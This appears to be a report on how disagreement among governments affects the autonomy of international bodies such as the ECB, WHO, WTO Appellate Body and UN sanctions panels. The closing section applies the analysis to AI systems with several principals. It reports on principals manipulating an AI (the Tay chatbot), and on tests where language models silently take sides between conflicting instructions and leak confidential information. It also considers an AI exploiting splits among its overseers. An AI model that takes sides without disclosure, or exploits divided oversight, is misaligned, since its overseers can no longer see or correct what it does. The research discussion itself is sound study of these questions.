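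A member government could refuse to pay without anyone else's consent. The UN General Assembly charged all members for the forces in Egypt and the Congo, but the Soviet Union would not pay for either, and France would not pay for the Congo. In 1962 the International Court of Justice advised that these were proper expenses of the organization, but the two governments still refused. Under the Charter, a member that falls two years behind loses its vote in the Assembly. The Assembly avoided nearly all formal votes in its 1964 session so that it would not have to apply this rule to a superpower, and in 1965 the United States stopped insisting that it be enforced.

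Hammarskjöld died in a plane crash in September 1961, on his way to talks about Katanga. The UN force stayed in the Congo until 1964 even though some governments refused to pay for it. But when the Council sent peacekeepers to Cyprus that year, it authorized them for three months at first and relied on voluntary contributions. The governments had changed the default, because this force would have to leave unless the Council voted to keep it.

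### The European Central Bank buys government bonds

The European Central Bank (ECB) sets interest rates for the countries that use the euro. The EU treaties make stable prices the ECB's main goal, forbid it to lend directly to governments, and forbid governments to give it instructions. Governments can amend the treaties only unanimously.

From 2010, investors feared that Greece and then several other countries would be unable to repay their debts. France and Italy came to favour some form of common borrowing, which Germany, the Netherlands and Finland opposed. The governments set up rescue funds but disagreed about how large to make them and how much risk to share.

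The ECB began buying the bonds of troubled governments from investors in May 2010, and eventually bought about €220 billion of them. In 2011, as it prepared to buy Italian bonds, its president and his designated successor wrote to Italy's prime minister asking for changes to pensions and labour law. In September 2012 the ECB offered to buy unlimited amounts of certain bonds. The offer calmed markets so well that the ECB never bought any under that programme. In January 2015 it announced a much broader programme of €60 billion a month, mainly in government bonds, to raise inflation, which had fallen below zero.

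The ECB itself started these programmes, and governments clearly disagreed about the alternatives. A principal that seriously tried to stop the ECB is harder to find. The best-known opponents were two successive heads of Germany's central bank, Axel Weber and Jens Weidmann. They sat on the ECB's Governing Council, where members are supposed to act independently of their governments, so they were part of the agent. Weidmann cast the only vote against the 2012 programme. Germany's government defended the programme the following year, when German citizens and politicians challenged it before the country's Constitutional Court. The German judges thought the ECB had probably exceeded its powers and referred the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which approved the programme in June 2015.

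Disagreement among the governments probably helped the ECB by giving it more reason to act than it would have had if they had agreed on common borrowing. Governments that could not support common borrowing may also have found it easier to tolerate bond purchases, on which no parliament had to vote. The bank's survival was not the result of a coalition trying and failing to overrule it.

The ECB made the 2012 programme easier for governments to accept. A country could benefit only if it first agreed to conditions from the governments' own rescue fund, where decisions normally require unanimity, so Germany could veto help for any country. The ECB would not have offered this veto if it had been fully exploiting its principals' disagreements. The 2015 programme was closer to the ECB's ordinary task of keeping prices stable, so critics found it harder to call it a new role.

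Governments enlarged the ECB's role deliberately as well. In 2013 they unanimously gave it the job of supervising the euro area's largest banks.

### Divisions inside the World Health Organization

Member states can also lose control of an organization because the agent itself is divided. The World Health Organization (WHO) has headquarters in Geneva, six regional offices and about 150 country offices. Graham (2014), in *International organizations as collective agents*, argues that such fragmentation makes an organization follow its mandate less closely because it weakens principals' ability to oversee, select and punish their agents. The evidence comes from the WHO's efforts to improve national health systems between 1982 and 2008.

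The governments of each WHO region elect its director, so the director-general in Geneva can't dismiss a regional director who ignores headquarters. In the 2017 article on errant agents, Heldt draws on Graham's research to report that the WHO's external auditor resigned after the African office refused to provide information. The auditor said she could no longer guarantee that auditing worked properly.

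Inspectors and auditors later found similar weaknesses. The UN's Joint Inspection Unit (2012) called for better ways to monitor regional directors and hold them to account. More than half of the audits of the African region issued between 2012 and 2015 gave an unsatisfactory overall rating, according to the WHO Regional Office for Africa's *Report on Managerial Compliance Activities and Audit matters* (2018). The WHO's internal auditors concluded that only half of the region's internal controls were working effectively.

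These failures could have happened without any disagreement among the WHO's members. Even if all the governments had wanted the same health policy, they would still have struggled to find out what a distant office was doing. Bad bookkeeping also doesn't expand the agent's role, so the failures give the central claim little support.

It can still be hard to tell disagreement within the agent from disagreement among its principals. A regional director who disregards headquarters in Geneva may be serving the governments that elected him. In that case the regional office is answering to a separate collective principal, and those governments may regard as good service what officials at headquarters see as disobedience.

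### How governments regain control

Heldt compares the WHO with the European Commission to explain why governments can rein in some agents and not others. In May and June 2015, the Commission's president, Jean-Claude Juncker, began discussing a bridge loan with Greece's prime minister, although euro-area governments opposed using the fund Juncker had in mind. Germany's finance minister, with Dutch and Finnish support, complained that the Commission had overstepped its mandate and suggested moving some of its powers to a new independent body.

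In Heldt's account, the governments regained control because the Commission already reported regularly to committees of finance officials, was not split into semi-independent regional offices, and faced a credible threat to its powers. The WHO's members had none of these advantages. During the 1980s the United States decided that the WHO had gone beyond its mandate by supporting the social policies that developing countries wanted. It turned to other agencies, such as the World Bank, while member states cut the WHO's regular budget and moved money into earmarked funds. They also added auditors and oversight committees. The WHO's permanent staff fell from 4,693 in 1991 to 3,846 in 1998, but had risen to 6,233 by 2014. Heldt attributes the recovery to new donors, above all the Gates Foundation, which gave almost as much in 2014 as the United States.

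The comparison can't show which advantage mattered most, because the two organizations differed in all of them. The Commission's defeat was also less complete than Heldt suggests. In July 2015 the EU's governments approved a bridge loan of about €7 billion to Greece from the same fund Juncker had proposed to use. They kept the decision for themselves, which is a kind of control, but they ended up adopting his policy.

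The Commission case suggests another explanation, which is what happens by default when governments disagree. Juncker could talk to Greece, but he couldn't lend it the money without the governments' approval, so disagreement among them would have blocked the loan. The ECB, by contrast, could buy bonds unless somebody stopped it.

A government that gives up on regaining control can leave the organization. The American withdrawal from the WHO has opened a major funding gap, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP's *Global health reform cannot wait for a new world order*. The WHO Regional Office for Africa cut its staff from 2,540 in January 2025 to 1,948 in July 2026. Other donors can't easily fill a gap of that size, so the protection Heldt describes has limits.

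### AIDS and the making of UNAIDS

The WHO's work on AIDS shows that an agent can shrink even when it has money and a mandate to grow. *Local orders in international organisations* (Hanrieder 2013) recounts how the WHO set up a special programme in 1987 under the direct authority of its director-general, Halfdan Mahler. Donors increased their yearly contributions from $30 million to $90 million by 1990. Many African governments feared the stigma of the disease and opposed Western AIDS policies, but the programme's head, Jonathan Mann, bypassed their regional office by hiring staff and managing money centrally.

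In 1988 Hiroshi Nakajima succeeded Halfdan Mahler as director-general of the World Health Organization (WHO). His support came mainly from developing countries, while the United States had preferred another candidate. He needed the regional directors to deliver votes for his re-election. He put the Global Programme on AIDS back under ordinary procedures, held up travel authorizations for its director, Jonathan Mann, and narrowed its work to medical matters. Mann resigned in 1990, and donors began giving less. By the late 1990s the WHO had three full-time AIDS professionals.

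The principals were divided both when the programme grew and when it shrank, but the head of the agency depended on different principals in each period. We could not have predicted the growth or the shrinkage from the extent of the governments' disagreement alone.

Five other UN bodies, including the World Bank and the children's agency UNICEF, also had AIDS programmes. In 1993 donor governments demanded a single organization to take over the work, and officials in all six agencies objected. Johnson and Urpelainen (2012), in *International Bureaucrats and the Formation of Intergovernmental Organizations*, ask why the donors then let those officials design it, when governments are usually expected to give less discretion to officials who disagree with them.

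Johnson and Urpelainen argue that governments sometimes have to give officials discretion in return for effort. Suppose governments need expert officials to design a new organization that will take work away from the officials' own. If the governments dictate everything, the officials can attend the meetings and keep their best ideas to themselves. Letting them shape the design gives them a reason to make it work. The more attached they are to the existing arrangement, the more discretion they need before the effort seems worthwhile. Johnson and Urpelainen expect this only when the design work is burdensome for the officials and they want less change than the governments do. Officials who want more change will work hard anyway, so the governments can safely restrict them.

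The donors first threatened to stop funding the six agencies' AIDS programmes, but the threat was not credible because they needed the agencies' knowledge and local contacts. They then let a committee of the agencies design the new body, UNAIDS, which began work in 1996. The agencies' officials initially wanted to choose the board themselves. They settled for a board with 22 rotating seats for states, permanent seats for the six agencies, and five seats for civil society groups. The agencies gained less than this suggests because, as Hanrieder points out, their seats had no vote.

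The two histories also differ on the WHO's bargaining power. Johnson and Urpelainen stress expertise the donors could not do without, but by Hanrieder's account the WHO had already been dismantling its AIDS programme for three years when the donors made their demand. By then, the other five agencies may have had more bargaining power than the WHO.

UNAIDS offers little support for the claim that disagreement among principals gives an agent autonomy. The donors agreed on what they wanted, and they gave officials discretion because they needed help. Johnson and Urpelainen's model even predicts that governments can't delegate an organization's design at all if they want very different things and the opponents can block the supporters.

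One comparison case shows how supporters can get around such opponents. During the 1973 oil crisis, the Organization for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) had an oil stockpile that it could release only if all its members agreed. Britain and France refused, so the staff could not act. Most of the members then got around the deadlock by creating the International Energy Agency, which allowed OECD staff to gain influence. They helped design the new agency and secured for their own head the right to nominate its director.

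In another of their cases, one dissatisfied government was enough to restrain an agency. Caribbean countries wanted help from the UN Environment Programme in setting up a regional body to fight marine pollution. The United States, which provided about a third of the agency's $40 million budget, thought the staff's plans too ambitious and cut its contribution. The new body went ahead in 1983, but without the specific targets the staff had wanted.

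### Does the agent still count as autonomous if it has backers?

In most of these cases, some governments wanted what the agent did. Every deadlock in the voting models also depends on some members preferring the agent's action, so their support is not enough to conclude that the agent had no autonomy and that those governments simply got their way through it.

It matters more whether the backers could have ordered the expansion themselves. If they could, they probably used the agent for convenience. If they had enough votes to block a reversal but not to order the expansion, it happened because the agent chose to begin it.

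At Suez, the backers could give the order and did. The airport closures in the Congo come closer to real autonomy, because a Soviet veto would have stopped Hammarskjöld's supporters on the Council from ordering them, even though those supporters could easily defeat the Soviet attempt to condemn them. The General Assembly might have ordered the closures, judging by its vote two weeks later, but probably not on the night of 5 September. The agent's speed therefore mattered as well as its principals' disagreement.

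The ECB had still more independence, because no group of governments could legally order it to buy bonds or to stop. Governments had granted that independence in the 1990s to keep politicians from interfering with monetary policy. Much of the bank's freedom was therefore delegated discretion, and the governments' later disagreements mainly affected how the bank used it.

Donors who earmark their money may not need votes. Hanrieder describes alliances in which a donor and a single WHO department start a programme that the membership as a whole never made a priority. Voluntary contributions grew from 20 percent of the WHO's budget in 1970 to nearly 80 percent in 2010, and the secretariat itself began describing the organization as overextended. This growth happened without a deadlock, and as with other earmarked projects, it is often unclear whether staff or donors started it.

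## Case histories of enforcement bodies that divided governments closed or disabled

Hammarskjöld's opponents could withhold money from his Congo force, but its mandate had no expiry date, so ending it required votes they didn't have. Other enforcement bodies have needed their overseers' agreement to renew a mandate each year or to fill a judge's seat when a term ended. In the voting models, requiring broader agreement makes the default outcome harder to change, and for these bodies the default was an expired mandate or an empty seat.

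| Body | If governments failed to agree | Who could block | Where the work went |
|---|---|---|---|
| WTO Appellate Body | Seats stayed empty | Any WTO member (the United States did) | Voluntary arbitration between some members |
| Joint investigation in Syria | Mandate lapsed | Any permanent Council member (Russia did) | The chemical weapons organization |
| UN panel on North Korea | Mandate lapsed | Any permanent Council member (Russia did) | A team run by eleven governments |
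| UN panel on Iran | Posts stayed empty, then the mandate lapsed | Any Council member on appointments, any permanent member on renewal (Russia and China did) | No replacement by October 2026 |

These cases can't show how often division closes an organization, but they do show how little a determined opponent may need.

### A court without judges

A World Trade Organization (WTO) panel rules first on trade disputes between governments. Until 2019, the loser could appeal to the Appellate Body, a standing court of seven members with four-year terms. Three of them heard each appeal.

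The WTO Appellate Body's rulings were very hard to reverse. A ruling took effect unless every government at the meeting agreed to reject it, and the government that had won was unlikely to do so. In theory, WTO members could adopt a different reading of a trade agreement by a three-quarters vote, but they decide almost everything by consensus. The Appellate Body's rulings were therefore about as hard to override as the European Court of Justice's interpretations of the EU treaties.

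The United States says the Appellate Body used this safety to make law. The WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026), which summarizes a meeting on 24 November, records the American complaint that the body created rights and obligations beyond the members' agreements. The United States compiled its own list of 56 examples from 2000 to 2019, and it had lost some of the disputes it complains about, such as Brazil's challenge to American cotton subsidies. But if the complaint is even partly right, this case fits the central claim well, because the agent read its powers broadly, a powerful principal objected, and the voting rule gave that principal no way to reverse the result.

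The members also appointed judges by consensus, but this hurt the Appellate Body because any one member could block an appointment. St. James reports in *WTO Appeals Paralysis Weakens Global Agricultural Trade Enforcement* that the United States has prevented new appointments since 2017. On 10 December 2019, the terms of two of the last three judges ended, which left too few to hear an appeal. All seven seats are now empty. In November 2026, 132 members, roughly four-fifths of the WTO, proposed for the 102nd time to start filling them, and the United States again refused.

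Governments can't leave the European Court of Justice without judges by failing to agree on new ones. Appointing a judge requires the agreement of all the member governments, but a judge whose term has ended stays in office until a successor takes over.

The United States could have blocked appointments long before 2017. Presumably, before then, it valued the Appellate Body more than it minded the rulings. If so, the Appellate Body may have had autonomy for years and then lost it when one government changed its mind.

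WTO panels still hear cases, but a panel's ruling can't take effect while an appeal is pending. Because there is nobody to hear appeals, a losing government can now leave a dispute unresolved indefinitely by appealing. Previously, it was bound by the ruling unless every member agreed to release it. *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional* (Kanth, 2026) reports that the United States filed such an appeal in February 2026, after a panel ruled on some of its tax credits, and blocked appointments to the Appellate Body for the 95th time at the same meeting.

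Brazil's complaint against new American tariffs shows how much of the system is left. On 24 November 2026 the United States objected to Brazil's request for a panel. A government can object only once, so Brazil can get its panel by asking again. If Brazil wins, it can't prevent the United States from appealing.

Some WTO members have agreed, under the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement, to have arbitrators hear appeals in disputes among themselves. This restores the appeal stage for those disputes, but the arrangement doesn't bind governments that haven't joined. In October 2026 members of the WTO discussed making panel rulings final, which would close the loophole by abolishing appeals. Trade β Blog's *Talks rich in ideas, but poor (so far) in prospects of agreement* (2026) was pessimistic about the wider reform talks that month. The consensus rule that lets the United States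 block the appointment of judges also lets it block reforms.

### Naming the attackers in Syria

During Syria's civil war, inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) confirmed several chemical attacks but had no authority to say who was responsible. In August 2015 the Security Council unanimously created the Joint Investigative Mechanism, run jointly by the UN and the OPCW, to identify the perpetrators. According to The Trench, a website on disarmament, the mechanism usually named Syrian military forces. Russia, Syria's ally, had supported creating the mechanism but came to reject its findings.

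Needing the Council to renew its mandate weakened the investigation even when the Council did so. According to the UN's record of a meeting on 24 October 2017, Uruguay's representative complained that the previous year's renewal had come late. He said the investigators had been unable to work for six months and many experienced staff had left.

At that October meeting, Russia vetoed a one-year extension that eleven of the fifteen members supported. Russia said it wanted to read the investigators' report on a sarin attack at Khan Shaykhun, due two days later, before deciding on the mandate. The report blamed Syria. On 16 November Russia vetoed a second American proposal, which again had eleven votes, and a rival Bolivian text also failed. The next day Russia vetoed a Japanese proposal for a 30-day extension, as *Security Council fails at fresh attempt to renew panel investigating chemical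 weapons* (2017) reports, and the mandate expired.

Russia argued that the investigation was flawed and needed reform, but it could block renewal of the mandate without convincing any other Council member. Only Bolivia joined it in voting against renewal. If the mandate had instead continued until the Council voted to end it, Russia would have needed nine votes and the consent of the United States, Britain and France.

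The investigation's supporters then took the task to the OPCW, where each member state has one vote and none has a veto. Britain and eleven other countries requested a special session, and in June 2018 the members voted to let the OPCW itself identify who was responsible for attacks. The proposal needed a two-thirds majority, though some news reports describe the vote as a simple majority. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, reports 82 votes in favour and 24 against, with 26 abstentions.

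The proposal passed because the OPCW counts only votes for and against, which meant it needed 71 of the 106 votes cast. If abstentions had counted towards the total, it would have needed 88 and failed. Abstentions therefore made the proposal easier to pass, unlike on the Security Council, where they make it harder to pass anything.

Because the Council was deadlocked, a large coalition of governments gave the OPCW an important new power, much as the General Assembly gave Hammarskjöld a peacekeeping force during the Suez crisis. OPCW officials didn't take the power themselves by exploiting the deadlock. Russia remained opposed. In *Statement by Mr G.V. Kalamanov* (2018), the head of the Russian delegation expressed "categorical disagreement" and warned against politicizing the OPCW. In November 2018 Russia and China tried and failed to obstruct the new arrangement, according to Al-Bab's *Syria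 chemical attacks* (2018), and the members approved money for it.

The OPCW's investigators have since blamed the Syrian air force for several attacks, starting with a report in April 2020. Members must still approve their budget, but Russia can't veto it. The investigators can only name those responsible, and binding UN penalties would have to come from the Security Council, where Russia still has its veto.

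### Monitoring North Korea

In 2009 the UN Security Council set up a panel of experts to investigate breaches of its sanctions on North Korea. The sanctions have no end date, so lifting them would take a new resolution, which the United States, Britain or France could veto. The panel's mandate needed regular renewal, so Russia or China could end the panel by vetoing a renewal, even though they couldn't end the sanctions.

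For 14 years the Council renewed the panel's mandate unanimously, even in 2022 and 2023, when relations among the permanent members were very poor after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. A researcher who measured their overall disagreement, perhaps by comparing their UN votes, would probably have expected the panel to close sooner. Russia's interest in this issue seems to have mattered more. Western governments accused Russia of buying North Korean weapons for the war, and the American representative said that in its last year the panel had begun reporting on Russia's own violations.

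On 28 March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel's mandate. Thirteen members voted to renew it and China abstained. Russia's representative called the panel "a weapon" that served the West by publishing biased information.

The two sides had tried to bargain first. According to the UN's record of the vote, the draft included several concessions, such as keeping the panel's midterm report confidential. Russia wanted a larger one, a one-year limit on the sanctions themselves. The panel's supporters would have gained another year of monitoring, but Russia could then have ended the sanctions the following year by vetoing their renewal. For the supporters, that would probably have been worse than losing the panel, because without a time limit the sanctions stayed in force by default.

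The investigators' conduct is harder to explain with the voting models, which predict that an agent that needs unanimous renewal will offer its most reluctant overseer terms it can accept. Yet the Syria investigators blamed Syria shortly before a renewal vote, and the North Korea panel reported on Russia. One reason may be that investigators have few compromises to offer. An inspectorate can visit fewer sites, but it is difficult to assign a government only part of the blame for a sarin attack. The experts may also have cared more about their professional reputations than about another year's work. Whatever the reason, the threat of closure did not make them obedient, which suggests that a veto over renewal can allow a government to close an agent without giving it much control over what the agent does before then.

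The committee that administers the sanctions survived and was still amending its list in November 2026. In October 2024, eleven governments, including the United States, Japan, South Korea and Britain, founded the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT), which took over the investigative work. Russia and China are not members.

The team's recent work suggests what such a replacement can do. MSMT's *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026) estimates that between 35,600 and 101,280 North Koreans were working abroad in at least 17 countries, mostly in China and Russia, and that these workers earned their government between $450 million and $800 million in 2025. The team notified 35 countries before publication and included some of their replies. Its information comes from the participating governments and open sources, so it is less independent than the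 UN panel, whose members the Secretary-General appointed. In principal–agent terms, it looks more like eleven principals doing a job together than an agent to which they have delegated it.

In a statement reproduced in Mr. Sanctions' *Joint Statement on Sanctions Evasion by North Korean Laborers* (2026), the eleven governments still ask the Council to re-establish the old panel with the same strength and structure. Some evidence suggests that evasion has grown without it. AsiaOne's *North Korea's sanctioned coal trade rebounds as UN monitoring lapses* (2026) reports a human rights group's finding that banned coal and mineral exports have recovered, using shipping routes through China and Russia. The panel's closure may not be the cause. If Russia had already decided to tolerate evasion, that decision could explain both the veto and the trade.

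### Sanctions that return by default

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran included a clause to prevent a veto of this kind. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and in return the Security Council lifted its sanctions. If Iran later broke the agreement, Russia or China could have vetoed any resolution to restore them. The Council's Resolution 2231 got around this with the "snapback" procedure, which works as follows:

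1. A government that is party to the agreement notifies the Council that Iran has seriously failed to keep its commitments.
2. The Council then has 30 days to pass a resolution that keeps the sanctions lifted.
3. If no such resolution passes, the old sanctions return.

The procedure leaves the veto in place but makes it useless to a government that wants to stop the sanctions. Britain, France or the United States could veto a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted, and a Russian or Chinese veto of that resolution would only help bring them back.

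The procedure was due to expire in October 2025, and Britain, France and Germany triggered it in August. On 19 September only Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted to keep the sanctions lifted, with nine members against and two abstaining. The resolution was five votes short, so it failed without a veto. Scoop's *UN Security Council Blocks China-Russia Resolution On Iran Sanctions* (2025) reports that a Russian and Chinese proposal to extend the agreement for six months failed by the same count a week later. According to the UN Secretariat, the sanctions returned on 27 September.

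Russia and China deny that the UN sanctions on Iran returned. Russia argues that the three European governments had no right to trigger the clause restoring them because they had skipped the agreement's procedure for settling disputes (UN News, 2025). It also says that Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025, removing Iran's nuclear programme from the Council's agenda. The Europeans and the United States reply that they followed the procedure and that the sanctions bind every country.

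The Council did not pass a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted, so the sanctions are back if the notification was valid, which Russia disputes. The clause specifies what happens if the Council can't agree on sanctions relief, but not who decides whether a government has triggered it properly. A default outcome works well only if the governments agree on what the default is. The Secretariat in effect took the European side by putting the old sanctions list back on its website, and Russia called the Secretariat's position unlawful.

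The quarrel has since severely weakened the bodies that would monitor the sanctions. Snapback revived a sanctions committee and authorized a panel of experts, but Council members had to approve the experts by consensus. The Associated Press's *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026) reports that the Secretary-General proposed names and the members never approved them. The panel therefore had a mandate for a year but no experts to carry it out.

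The United States also complained that two members were blocking the committee's regular 90-day report. In June 2026 Russia objected even to holding a meeting on the subject. It lost by eleven votes to two, with two abstentions, because permanent members cannot veto procedural decisions. The Council could therefore discuss the problem, though it still could not solve it. According to the UN's account of the meeting, Liberia proposed that the Secretariat report on Iran temporarily, which would have given part of the task to existing officials.

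On 17 September 2026 Russia and China vetoed an American proposal to extend the panel's mandate by a year. The vote was again eleven to two in favour, with two abstentions. The United States said the experts would have exposed prohibited dealings between Iran and its partners. Russia replied that the panel had no legal basis. The mandate expired later that month.

Britain's ambassador told the General Assembly on 1 October that the sanctions on Iran remained fully in force but that the panel would no longer operate (*UK Says UN Sanctions on Iran Remain in Force*, 2026). One option was to copy the North Korean arrangement, using a team that included Britain, France, Germany and the United States. That day, the American government was pressing for a new multilateral body to monitor the sanctions (Massoud, *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions*, 2026).

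Snapback protected the sanctions from a veto but did not protect the experts who would monitor them. Its designers could have protected the experts too by letting the Secretary-General appoint them without the members' approval and by keeping the panel in place for as long as the sanctions lasted. A government that wanted to close the panel would then have needed a new resolution. Russia and China might not have accepted such terms in 2015, and even a fully staffed panel couldn't have made them enforce sanctions they considered void.

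### What a government gains by closing a body

The supporters of a closed body can often continue its work if they find or create another organization to do it. In the Syrian case they could use the OPCW, which already had authority over chemical weapons, a treaty that bound Syria and a voting rule that let a large majority prevail. No similar organization was available to monitor sanctions on North Korea, so the supporters formed their own group.

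A group of like-minded governments is less likely to become deadlocked, but the governments it most needs to influence may be outside it. The sanctions team can report on workers in Russia but can't make Russia send them home. The UN panel couldn't compel Russia either, but it spoke for a body Russia belonged to, and Russia had repeatedly voted to renew the panel. The WTO's arbitration arrangement has a similar limit, since a government that expects to lose appeals can decline to join.

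Moving the task can also leave the government that blocked the old body worse off. Before November 2017 Russia could threaten to close the temporary investigation in Syria at every renewal, but within a year the OPCW had a team that Russia could not close alone. Russia might have done better to accept the old investigation in return for changes to its methods, although it may not have expected its opponents to win two-thirds of the votes in The Hague. Its veto on North Korea has harmed it less so far. The replacement team has no UN mandate, and North Korea can dismiss its findings as the work of hostile governments. In October 2026 eleven countries and the European Union issued a statement citing those findings to support continued sanctions, and North Korea called it a "strategic failure", according to Yonhap's *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic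 failure'* (2026).

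## AI systems that answer to several principals

If an AI system monitored the sanctions on Iran, someone would still have to write its instructions, supply its computers and be able to shut it down. Governments that shared these powers could disagree about how to use them, even though there would be no experts' posts for them to leave empty. The evidence on the effects of such disagreement comes from mathematical models, tests of language models given conflicting instructions, and proposals for international AI bodies.

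### Why principals exaggerate

An assistance game is a model in which a machine helps a person without knowing at first what the person wants, and learns by watching. With one person, the machine and the person have the same goal, so the person has good reason to teach the machine honestly. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) extends the model to any number of people. The machine tries to maximize the sum of their payoffs, but each person cares only about their own, so they may gain by misleading the machine.

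Suppose the five states in the voting models, which want inspection levels of 2, 4, 5, 6 and 9, use an AI that adopts the average of their requests. If they are all honest, it chooses 5.2. But the state that wants 6 can raise the average to 6 by claiming to want 10. Fickinger and colleagues show that a person can quickly calculate the best exaggeration against one common method of learning from demonstrations, so designers can't assume that manipulation will be too difficult. They give the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users in 2016. Pranksters fed it extreme messages, and within a day it was posting racist comments.

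The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved that if people's preferences can take any form, the only procedures nobody can manipulate are those that let one person choose, those that allow just two outcomes, and random mixtures of these. When all the options lie on one line, an AI can prevent manipulation by adopting the middle request. If that request is 5, a state that wants 6 gains nothing by claiming 10. But governments would usually want an AI enforcer to settle several issues at once.

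Fickinger and colleagues propose discouraging exaggeration by making each principal bear direct consequences of its own request. For example, each government might have to accept at its own sites whatever level of inspection it requests for everyone. The state that wants 6 but claims 10 would then have to accept 10 itself. If people care enough about such direct consequences, they never gain by lying. Weaker consequences also help. In a vote among three people on three options, giving the direct consequences the same weight as the machine's decision reduces the share of preferences that leave room for manipulation from one-third to one-ninth.

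Later work has found other settings in which a party gains nothing by misreporting its preferences. *The Alignment Game* (2025) proves this for a model in which two parties repeatedly select what an AI learns from. Halpern (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, reviews research on how to combine many people's feedback when training AI, including proofs that some methods violate basic requirements for group decisions.

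Exaggeration would also make an AI's autonomy harder to measure. An AI that expected governments to overstate their demands might discount what they asked for, and an outsider could easily mistake this for disobedience.

### When principals disagree about the facts

Governments may also have different beliefs about the world. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, start from a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. It concerns policies that are Pareto-optimal, meaning that no change could help one principal without hurting another. If the principals share the same beliefs, an agent can follow such a policy by giving each principal's interests a fixed weight and maximizing the total. (*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) questions whether AI systems should aggregate preferences at all, on practical, political and philosophical grounds.)

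Critch and Russell prove that the weights have to change over time if the principals' beliefs differ. Suppose two governments start with equal weight, but government A thinks there is an 80 percent chance that a third country is secretly training a banned AI system, while government B thinks the chance is 20 percent. If their shared AI finds the banned system, A's weight becomes four times B's. If it finds that there is none, B's becomes four times A's. Both governments can accept this in advance because each expects to be right.

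The government that turned out to be wrong would then have an agent that favoured its rival, and might be unable to change the arrangement without the rival's consent. It would probably see the AI's conduct as slack, even though the AI was doing what both governments had agreed to.

### What language models do with conflicting instructions

Du (2026), in *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, asked three language models to pick one of five options for two users who had each rated every option. In one case, the first user gave option C a 1 and option D a 4, while the second gave C a 9 and D a 4. C has the highest total, but D is better for the less satisfied user. In 1,200 of Du's 2,000 sets of ratings, the option with the highest total was different from the one that was best for the less satisfied user. The table shows how often the models chose an option in those cases without first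 asking the users how to weigh their preferences.

| Who was to decide how to weigh the preferences | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5 | Qwen 3.6 Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not specified | 93.3% | 97.9% | 96.1% |
| The users | 0.08% | 0% | 0% |
| The model | 100% | 100% | 100% |

When the users kept the decision, the models almost always explained the alternatives and asked which rule to use. When the users left it to the model, the choice varied by model. With randomly generated ratings, GPT and Qwen picked the option with the highest total about 80 percent of the time and Claude 53 percent. All three could apply either rule perfectly when told to. Repeating an identical request changed the choice in 8 to 20 percent of cases, depending on the model.

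The models therefore settled disagreements themselves when nobody had told them not to. This resembles Hammarskjöld's reading of his vague Congo mandate. However, no user tried to overrule the models, so the experiment doesn't show whether division among the users would have protected the models' choices. It does suggest that governments could remove much of this freedom by writing a rule for disagreements into the AI's instructions. An instruction to ask the principals would work less well, because a deadlocked board might never answer.

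The users in Du's experiment could at least see that they disagreed. In *Silent Arbitration*, Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) tested whether models reveal that their instructions conflict. They gave five small and medium-sized models pairs of opposing roles, such as buyer and seller, with equal authority. The models mentioned the conflict in 96 percent of responses when asked whether the roles were compatible, but in only half when given ordinary tasks.

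The models followed one role in 45 percent of responses, compromised in 30 percent, kept the two roles separate in 23 percent and refused in 2 percent. About a third of the compromises leaned towards one side, and 62 percent of those between buyer and seller favoured the buyer. Both roles came from a single prompt, so there were no real principals who could object or withdraw. But the results suggest that governments couldn't reliably tell from an AI's decisions when it had taken sides.

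Governments might try to avoid the problem by ranking themselves in order of authority. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models that served several simulated users with different levels of authority. When the users' instructions conflicted, nearly all the models became less accurate at carrying out the ones they should have followed. Accuracy fell from 86 to 62 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 94 to 87 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The test measured how well models obey a ranking set by the researchers, and rival governments might never agree on one.

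Their tests of secrecy may matter more for an AI enforcer, which would probably hold confidential information from governments that distrust one another. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 to 91.1 over ten rounds of requests. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.9 for privacy but only about 60 for helping users who were entitled to the information. A government could reasonably object to an enforcer that leaked its confidential information or withheld information it was entitled to see.

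A model may also give weight to an instruction because of where it appears. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) compares how models respond when instructions in the system message, which a developer normally writes, conflict with those in the user's message. Of eight models, three gave extra weight to the system message, three gave extra weight to the user's message, and two showed no clear effect. So a model wouldn't necessarily favor the instructions of a government that controlled its system message.

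Developers have since released stronger models, which may handle conflicts better. A more basic limitation is that none of these tests let a model take on a new task that some of its principals opposed. The tests show how models arbitrate between principals, which is only part of the evidence needed for the central claim about divided overseers.

An AI can also serve two parties without the power to decide between them. In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026), a neutral model learns each side's interests in confidence and proposes a new deal, which takes effect only if both accept. The model can still influence the outcome through its choice of proposal, as agents do in the voting models.

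### Who would control an international AI project?

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) examines the organization that built the first global network of communications satellites. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do essentially all the economically valuable mental work people can.) The United States and its allies founded Intelsat in 1964. The United States began with 60.1 percent of the votes, and the rules guaranteed it a permanent majority. Important decisions also needed 12.5 percent of the votes from other members.

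Intelsat had a rule for breaking deadlocks on certain matters, including the budget and launches. If members had not agreed after 60 days, the extra votes required fell to 8.5 percent. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly that share, so the European members could delay a decision but not block it. A similar rule would give an AI less time to exploit a split among its overseers. Intelsat's founders also agreed to renegotiate, and from 1973 the American share was capped at 40 percent.

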